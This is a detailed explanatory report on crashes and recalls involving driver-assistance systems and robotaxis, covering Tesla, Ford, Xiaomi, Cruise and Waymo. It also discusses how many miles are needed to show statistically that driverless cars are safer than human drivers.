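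A camera aimed at the driver's face is better in principle, and Ford uses one in BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 in which Fords on BlueCruise hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, killing three people. In both cases, a vehicle ahead had swerved around the stationary car just before the crash. In San Antonio, the driver kept looking away from the road, apparently at the navigation screen, but every brief glance ahead reset the camera's timer. In Philadelphia, the driver was drunk, speeding and probably using a phone. Ford's system couldn't distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held up in the same line of sight.

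The Ford crashes suggest that inattention isn't limited to Tesla or its customers. Uber's operator showed the same automation complacency. More reliable software could leave fewer errors for people to catch but make them even less attentive.

### Two to four seconds in Anhui

A crash in China shows that a driver can respond to the warning and still be too late. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was travelling on an expressway in Anhui province with its driver-assistance system on. Roadworks had closed the carriageway ahead and diverted traffic to the other side. Three university students died when the car hit a concrete barrier and burned.

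Three days later, Xiaomi published a timeline based on the car's data. The car was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph). About eight minutes before the crash, it had warned the driver to hold the wheel. When it detected the obstruction, it sounded an alert and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, steering and braking. The car crashed between two and four seconds after the alert, at about 97 km/h.

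A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 74 m to stop from 116 km/h, plus another 48 m if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, for a total of about 122 m. At that speed, it covers 64 m in two seconds and 129 m in four. A driver with four seconds, the upper end of Xiaomi's range, therefore had almost no margin, and a driver with two seconds could not have stopped in time. The timeline comes from Xiaomi, but this part of it reflects poorly on the company's own product. In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 SU7s for a software update because the system might not adequately recognise, handle or warn of some extreme situations.

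### What NHTSA counted

NHTSA investigated Autopilot again in 2021, after several Teslas hit emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. The table regroups the figures in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| What investigators concluded | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
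| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta crash | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully in use, or crash unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Too little information to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA treated the 467 crashes in the first three rows as relevant to Autopilot's design. For 109 of the frontal crashes, it could estimate how long the hazard had been visible. An attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before the crash in 59 of them, and at least ten seconds before in 19. Yet in 82% of the incidents where investigators could identify the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

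The third row shows a different kind of failure, in which a Tesla driver turned the wheel firmly enough to switch off Autosteer but the cruise control stayed on. Some drivers apparently didn't notice that they had switched Autosteer off, and the car drifted off the road at speed with nobody steering. In NHTSA's tests, other makers' systems paused when the driver steered and then resumed automatically. The agency called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that would operate almost anywhere. It also objected to the name Autopilot.

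These figures can't show how often Autopilot crashes, or whether it crashes more than people driving unaided. Investigators started from crashes, so the figures leave out the many errors that drivers caught in time. They are still good evidence of a pattern, because investigators examined video or logs in many cases instead of relying on the reports alone.

### The recall and the doubts about it

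In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot that it had sold in the United States. It accepted in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", though it said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla issues OTA recall to improve Autopilot safeguards*, included more prominent alerts, extra checks when a driver uses Autosteer away from motorways, and suspension of Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention.

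NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the agency's investigation in April 2024, described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The same day, the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. By then, at least 20 cars with the recall's software update had crashed, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). When the agency tested the old and new software with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began.

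That inquiry appears to still be open in late 2026. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that nearly 99% of the cars had received the update by January. Repairs are easy to deliver over a mobile connection, and the completion rate doesn't measure whether drivers now watch the road.

In October 2024, NHTSA also opened an inquiry into Full Self-Driving, covering about 2.4 million cars, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency wanted to know whether the system could detect when visibility was too poor for its cameras. In October 2025, it opened another inquiry, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and steered into oncoming lanes. Opening an inquiry does not mean NHTSA has found a defect.

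NHTSA can close an investigation without clearing the product. *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (Reuters, 2026) reported that on 2 July 2026 the agency ended a four-year inquiry into 695,000 Teslas over sudden slowing with nothing in front of them. NHTSA cited a low demonstrated hazard but said it had not concluded that there was no defect.

### "Engaged" does not mean "caused"

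In 2026, reporters uncovered several fatal crashes by working backwards from the reports that Tesla files under NHTSA's Standing General Order. Lambert (2026) found in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla had blacked out the narrative in 99.9% of these reports. It had also nearly always blacked out the software version and whether the road was one the system was meant for. Tesla calls the blacked-out details confidential business information. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none of their narratives.

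The city, month, time, vehicle and speed remain visible, so Lambert matched them with local news stories about fatal crashes. In two of these, summarised in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), the Tesla had stopped in a motorway lane. On 6 October 2025, a truck struck a stationary Model 3 on Interstate 4 in Florida and pushed it into a second truck. On 31 October, just after 3 a.m., a pickup hit another stationary Model 3 from behind in Mesa, Arizona. Both Tesla drivers died, and Tesla told NHTSA it had verified that driver assistance was engaged.

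Those facts fit several explanations. The system may have braked for something that wasn't there. The NTSB had also described years earlier how Autopilot turns on the hazard lights and stops in the current lane when a driver ignores every warning. If a driver had fallen ill or asleep, the car may have done what Tesla designed it to do, and the question would then be whether stopping there is safe. A breakdown or an earlier collision is also possible. The blacked-out narrative might show which explanation is correct.

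The same caution applies to a crash on Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, on 22 August 2026. A Tesla Model Y ran off the left side of the road, crossed the grass median, hit a tree and struck an oncoming SUV, killing its driver, Phillip Eastman. State police said the Tesla's driver lost control. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had marked the system "Verified Engaged" in its report. Autosteer may have steered the car off the road, or the driver may have overridden Autosteer by grabbing the wheel seconds before. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases of the same kind.

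*NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported in July that the driver in a fatal 2026 crash in Texas had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The crash had at first looked like another failure of Full Self-Driving, and NHTSA was also investigating it. According to *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026), the agency reviewed other incidents for a separate petition and found no evidence in them for some owners' claims that the car's electronics cause sudden acceleration.

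In NHTSA's older and larger Autopilot review, investigators set aside 11 of the 29 fatal crashes because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot wasn't fully in use, or the crash was unrelated. They could do so because they had access to material that isn't public.

The raw number of Tesla reports is also easy to misread. Tesla files about 85% of all reports on Level 2 crashes, but Lambert accepts that its cars probably drive the most miles with such systems on. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically. The NTSB found that Ford's cars did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off, and that the federal database is probably incomplete as a result.

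### Whose failure is it?

Tesla says that its systems require an attentive driver and that it makes this clear. The 2017 Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits, and drivers had to accept a list of conditions before using Autosteer. The company also cites its published crash rates as evidence of safety. Its argument has some merit, since the man who died at Mountain View knew about the fault at that interchange, and the drunk driver in Philadelphia would have been dangerous in any car.

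The NTSB answers that carmakers can foresee this misuse and should design for it. In 2020, it called NHTSA's approach "misguided" for waiting until problems occurred, and in 2024 NHTSA itself wrote of "foreseeable misuse". The critics have the better case on the frontal crashes. When drivers fail in the same way in hundreds of cars, and in other makers' cars too, another reminder to pay attention is unlikely to change much. A driver can still be legally responsible for a crash that a better design would have prevented.

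The strongest evidence for the claim that weak quality assurance lies behind such failures is that alternatives already existed in 2017. In its report that year on the Williston crash, the NTSB pointed out that cars could already check whether a road suited the system, and that Cadillac was about to sell a car with an infrared camera that tracked the driver's head. The NTSB asked Tesla to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and to monitor drivers better, but Tesla did not issue a recall until six years later.

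## What do robotaxi accidents and recalls show?

A robotaxi has no driver, so nobody on board can correct the software when it goes wrong. The car can request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere sends it advice. Most of the public record in the United States comes from Waymo and from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that no longer runs robotaxis.

### Cruise and the wrong kind of impact

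On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in central San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over before it stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7 mph while she was trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

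After a collision, Cruise's software would either keep the car where it was or have it pull over to clear the lane, depending on how the software classified the impact. In its recall filing that November, which covered 950 cars, Cruise told NHTSA that the software had misclassified this collision as a side impact and therefore commanded the car to pull over.

The engineering firm Exponent examined the car's data for a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and published in January 2024. One of the car's side cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car stopped the second time because the software detected a mismatch in wheel speeds and treated it as a mechanical fault. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would have checked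 before driving on.

As in Tempe, a misclassification led to the wrong behaviour, and the design had no second check. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, and San Francisco officials had complained for months about Cruise cars blocking streets. A stricter rule could have kept the car stopped after any collision until an employee had checked the camera images. That rule would not depend on classifying the impact correctly, but it would leave more cars stopped in traffic.

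California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars on 24 October over what the company had told regulators. Quinn Emanuel counted more than 100 employees who knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the day after the crash. At those meetings, staff played a video of it, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but didn't mention the dragging aloud. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency.

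In a report that Cruise paid for, Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. In 2024 the company paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, then admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false one and paid another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service that December.

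### Waymo's eight recalls

The table lists eight recalls that Waymo filed between February 2024 and November 2026. The first six rows are based on Waymo's filings with NHTSA. The last two rows, for recalls filed on 19 November 2026, are based on Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Claims Journal (2026), *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*.

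| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Cause, as Waymo described it | Remedy | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup | Wrong prediction of how a vehicle towed at an angle would move | Software, December 2023 to January 2024 | None |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole while pulling over | Low damage score for the pole, no hard road edge on the map | Software and map, May to June 2024 | None |
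| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | The way the software detected the barriers or responded to them | Software, November to December 2024 | None |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for school buses, then drove on too early | Software put not blocking the bus ahead of waiting for it | Software, November 2025 | None |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded road but did not stop | None given | Interim limits on where and when cars drive | None mentioned |
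| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway work zones | Wrong priority between hazards, failure to recognise the zone, or both | Software and operational changes, June 2026 | None mentioned |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Failure to recognise and avoid closed lanes | In development; cars stay off freeways | None |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for an officer directing traffic; one collision | Something blocked the officer from view | Software, complete by 6 November | Not stated |

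NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect, but it is blank or marked "not reported" in all the filings for the first six rows. The causes in the table come from Waymo's descriptions of each defect, which seldom identify the component at fault.

In several of these cases, the car detected the object and the error came in a later processing step. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo describes a car that hit a wooden pole in a Phoenix alley. The perception software had given the pole a low damage score, apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. The crash also required a gap in the map, a planned path that ran into the pole, and no other object nearby that the car would have steered around.

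The flood recall is a clearer example. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car on a 40 mph road that detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The software detected the hazard but responded too weakly, so better cameras would not have helped.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with gates and chains between December 2022 and December 2024. Waymo attributed some to detection and others to the vehicle's response, without saying which were which. Waymo says it was already working on the problem when NHTSA opened its investigation, a year before the recall, and that its update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions.

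The collisions with a towed pickup show how one software error can affect a whole fleet. In December 2023 a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards through Phoenix, at an angle that left it sticking out into the next lane. A Waymo car wrongly predicted the pickup's path and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). A human driver's misjudgement is individual, but every Waymo car running the same software is liable to make the same mistake in the same situation. The freeway incidents repeated this pattern on a larger scale.

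### School buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers must stop and wait. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) gives Waymo's unusually specific explanation of why its cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses. The software had long included a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then made the car drive past the bus while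 children might be crossing.

The defect came from combining the new predictions with a rule against blocking the bus, and from ranking that rule above waiting for the bus. Neither the rule nor the predictions were obviously wrong alone. Keeping out of a bus's way is usually good driving, and the filing doesn't suggest that the new predictions were worse in general. Waymo reversed the ranking, which was a sensible repair because the car should then stay still even when the prediction is wrong.

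Waymo's own monitoring had detected the first known case on 22 September. On 30 October the company decided on an urgent fix, which it installed between 5 and 17 November, and on 2 December it decided on a recall. NHTSA sent Waymo detailed questions the next day in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions.

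By 5 December, the Austin school district in Texas had counted more incidents, 20 that school year, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. If Waymo was right that only 12 citations came from the fault it had found, some of the other incidents may have had causes that the update didn't address.

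A district spokesperson said the 20th citation came after Waymo had said the problem was fixed. Texas authorities asked the company to suspend service in school districts, but it refused, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

### The wrong answer from Michigan

On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, this time after a person gave it false information. The NTSB gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., the bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

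The car then sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, four before the Waymo car and one after it. Nobody was hurt.

The software correctly stopped the car for the bus, but the design allowed one person's answer to a yes-or-no question to send the car past the bus. The November update addressed how the software ranked two driving rules, so it could not have prevented this incident, in which a human gave the wrong information. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent said no. If the agent's picture was blurred or delayed, the system would need a different repair than if the agent misread a clear picture.

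SAE International classes remote assistance as advice, with the automated system still doing the driving. In the Austin incident, the car had no apparent way to reject bad advice, so this distinction made little practical difference. A more cautious design could assume a bus's signals are on whenever they might be, until the bus moves off or a second person agrees that the way is clear. Some cars would then wait behind buses unnecessarily, but that is a minor problem compared with hitting a child.

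### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency acted because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA has not yet found the remedy inadequate, but it will assess it and look for the causes of the later incidents.

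The rate of incidents per bus encounter could have fallen after the fix, even though the later incidents outnumber the earlier ones. The faulty version was in wide use for only about two months, so if NHTSA's count runs into 2026, the period after the fix is several times longer. The count shows that the behaviour continued, but not whether the same fault survived the update, a later version brought it back, or remote staff and other faults caused the new cases.

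Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and only violations that are seen or recorded lead to citations. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, but the safety engineer Phil Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports in Atlanta depend on people who happen to be watching.

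Before the query opened, Koopman's main question was whether the fault was old or new. If it was old, Waymo had failed to notice it or failed to act. If it was new, Waymo's many safe miles with earlier software were little evidence of how the current version would behave near a school bus. Waymo's filing is evidence that the fault it describes was new, since the behaviour appeared with one software release. Koopman also estimates that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at passing school buses, but calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure.

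### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to selected customers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025 (Moran, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis to drive on US freeways for the first time*). Within six months, its robotaxis had problems with roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents.

In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April failed to recognise signs marking closed ramps, drove past them and entered planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken operational measures to make its cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and into active roadworks. The Washington Times (2026) quoted a passenger, Elliot Slade, as saying that his car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. Waymo restricted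 freeway driving again the next day.

The Phoenix incidents at least began as errors of perception. In its filing, Waymo attributed the Bay Area incidents to cars giving too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". This wording leaves open which fault occurred. Either would put a car among the workers, but they need different fixes. A car that mistakes cones for harmless clutter needs better recognition, while one that recognises a closed lane but enters it to get away from a merging truck needs a different ranking of dangers.

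Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles and filed the recall on 17 June. The first version of the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), described the remedy in one general sentence. According to the more detailed amended version of 2 July, the new software was meant to recognise work zones better, rank them more appropriately against other hazards, and slow the car if it might already be in one. Waymo also expanded the help that remote staff could give to a car inside a work zone, which makes the quality of that help more important.

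It began installing the update on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. The last cars received the update on 29 June.

The problem had returned by autumn, and Waymo recorded eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November it made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

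The filings describe at least 13 incidents in about five weeks in the spring and 11 in about six weeks in the autumn. The fleet had grown by then, and the filings don't say how many freeway miles the cars drove or how many work zones they passed correctly. The June update may have lowered the rate of incidents, but neither it nor the changes in April and on 6 November made the cars dependable around closed lanes.

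Two incidents led California to act. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold back traffic while crews clear the road ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by the first one they encountered but slowing down anyway. The Waymo car kept trying to pass, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

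On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" and called them an imminent hazard to public safety (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the five areas where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

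Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said nobody had been hurt on Highway 101. It often answers criticism by citing its overall crash record, which it says is far better than human drivers'. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways, and has set no date for their return.

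The word "isolated" is hard to reconcile with the record, because thirteen cars had entered work zones in the spring and Waymo had recalled its freeway fleet in response. The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, including those with Waymo's sixth-generation system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. Waymo is still working on a remedy and is keeping its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime.

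The other recall filed that day also involved temporary human instructions. A Waymo car was following an officer's directions at a junction when something briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. The software may have responded as if the officer had stopped directing traffic. A human driver would normally remember the last signal and wait for the next.

### The child in Santa Monica

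At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the school and the car. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and hurried across the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent called 911.

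When NHTSA opened its investigation five days later, it wrote instead that she ran from behind a double-parked SUV. It also wrote that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. The NTSB had the video, so its account is probably more accurate, though it may still change.

In its own account, published that month, Waymo said that the girl came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV, that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and that it braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB has not confirmed the 6 mph figure or the comparison with a human driver.

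If Waymo's numbers are right, the car reacted fast, but it may still have been going too fast beforehand. NHTSA is looking into whether it was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier.

Waymo's figures allow a rough check of how much a lower speed would have mattered. By the stopping-distance formula used for the Uber car, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. A car doing 15 mph and braking equally hard from the same point would therefore have stopped just short of her. This ignores that a slower car would have arrived later, when the girl was somewhere else. Still, driving 2 mph slower could plausibly have prevented the collision, and a careful driver might well slow down that much beside a line of cars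 dropping off children.

Both investigations remained open in November 2026. Until they finish, the crash is weak evidence of a software defect. The software may have performed as designed, and the design may have allowed too much speed near a school.

### Why a software recall is easy to issue and hard to verify

Waymo owns its whole fleet and can send new software to every car, whereas a carmaker recalling a faulty airbag has to find the owners, persuade them to visit a garage and replace a part. In four of its first six recalls, Waymo had finished the update before it filed the notice, and in the recall over gates and chains it had finished more than four months before. It can therefore report on the day it files that 100% of the affected cars have the remedy. As with Tesla's Autopilot recall, that figure measures only how many cars received the update, not whether the update fixed the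 defect.

Checking the behaviour takes exposure, meaning enough repeats of the situation in which the fault used to appear. If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of encounters, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* encounters is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If a fault occurs with probability *p* at each encounter, the chance of seeing none in *n* encounters falls to about 5% when *n* reaches 3 ÷ *p*. Suppose the old software illegally passed one in every thousand school buses it met. The updated cars would need to meet about 3,000 buses without a violation before anyone could be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen. A large fleet can do that quickly if someone counts every encounter. Rarer faults take much more driving to test for. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in San Francisco, with a risk of serious injury, might recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. By the same rule,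 showing on the road that the repair had worked would have taken 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision.

Engineers can shorten this by replaying recorded incidents in a simulator and creating variations of them, as Google did after its car hit the bus. But outsiders rarely see the results. Waymo's school-bus filing mentions testing only in the phrase "Following successful validation" and doesn't give the scenarios, the number of trials or the failure rate. A simulation also contains only the situations somebody thought to include, so it would miss a remote assistant giving the wrong answer unless the test covered the staff as well.

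A repair that works in one version of the software may not work in the next. Waymo routinely notes in its filings that its cars receive the latest release, and a new release caused the school-bus fault. Each update therefore has to pass the old tests again (regression testing).

Restrictions on where the cars go are easier to check. Waymo temporarily kept its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely, and anyone can see whether a robotaxi is on the freeway. Such limits still depend on good forecasts and maps, and they don't fix the fault in the software. NHTSA marked Waymo's flood recall notice "Remedy Not Supplied" and required the company to file an amended report describing a permanent remedy.

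## Do the accidents mean that driverless cars are less safe than people?

The crashes and recalls described so far don't show whether driverless cars are less safe than people, because comparing crash rates requires the distance driven as well as the number of crashes. Failures by driverless cars also get more attention than ordinary crashes. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, according to figures that Waymo cites, and very few made national news, but a robotaxi that drives past a school bus can set off a federal investigation.

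The list of accidents also gets longer as a fleet drives more miles. Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix rose from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, so at a constant crash rate, Waymo would have had about 280 times as many crashes there in 2024 as in 2020.

### What makes a comparison fair

The crash rate for human drivers has to come from similar roads, since busy city districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. It also has to be based on the same definition of a crash as the driverless figure, and matching the definitions is difficult.

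Until June 2025, companies had to tell NHTSA about any contact that caused damage, however slight. Ordinary drivers in most states need to report only crashes with injuries or damage above about $1,000, and many don't report even those. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported. In the study behind that summary, *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the narratives of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them to the police.

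Counting only crashes that end with a tow doesn't solve the problem, because companies tow any automated car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is trivial. In the federal reports analysed in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159.

The comparison also depends on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed cars, so the matching figure is 3.3. Using 1.9 instead overstates the robotaxis' crash rate relative to human drivers by about 70%.

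### How many miles are enough?

The calculation for checking a recall repair also works with miles in place of encounters. Applied to *n* miles without a death, it gives the highest death rate that such a record leaves plausible:

*95% upper limit on the death rate ≈ 3 ÷ n*

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

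Driving those 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are probably no worse than people. One death would raise the upper limit on the death rate to about 4.7 ÷ *n* and the distance needed to 435 million miles.

Showing that the cars are better takes much longer. If people have a death rate λ₀ and the cars a lower rate λ, the distance needed is roughly

*n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (λ₀ − λ))²*

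The first number in the inner brackets limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the second gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars are 20% safer than people, the test requires about 11 billion miles. Because the formula squares the difference between the two rates, cars that are only 5% safer would require 215 billion. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same test for a 20% improvement in reported injuries requires only 161 million miles.

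Waymo's fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would take about 16 months to drive 275 million miles and more than 50 years to drive 11 billion miles.

The death rate for human drivers also changes over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the American rate as 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022. About 224 million miles without a death would be enough to show that driverless cars match that rate.

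These calculations ignore everything about a car except its mileage. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher whose group reworked the problem objects that nobody develops a car without taking precautions first. It is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. Strong claims are still hard to prove this way, and the result depends heavily on the starting confidence, which outsiders have little way to check.

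### What a software update does to the old miles

The 3 ÷ *n* formula works only if the death rate stays the same for all *n* miles, and a new software release can change that rate. Waymo's driverless total rose by about 44 million miles, from 127 million at the end of September 2025 to 170.7 million at the end of December, according to Waymo and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring such cars. Even if one version of the software had driven all of those 44 million miles without a death, that record alone would rule out only death rates above about 6.8 per 100 million miles, six times the rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

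Miles driven on earlier software releases should still count as evidence of a car's safety, because most of the software carries over from one release to the next, but they shouldn't count in full, because a single release introduced Waymo's school-bus fault. How much they should count depends on what the new release could have affected, which can't be determined from mileage.

Waymo pools the miles driven by all versions of its system, because splitting them would leave too few for firm conclusions. This is a sensible way to find out whether the fleet has hurt fewer people than human drivers would have, but it reveals little about whether a recent version is safe. To approve each release, Waymo relies on testing and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use.

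### What the Waymo studies found

On 24 September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had been in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The claim covers about 271 million driverless miles up to the end of June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison group is everyone who drives passenger vehicles on surface streets in those areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo's figures imply that its cars were in three such crashes, while human drivers would have been in about 58. Both numbers include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

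Teoh and his co-authors did their study for IIHS, independently of Waymo, though they used its mileage data. They compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by people in the urban areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, excluding freeways. Sixty-four Waymo crashes met their reasonable-person standard.

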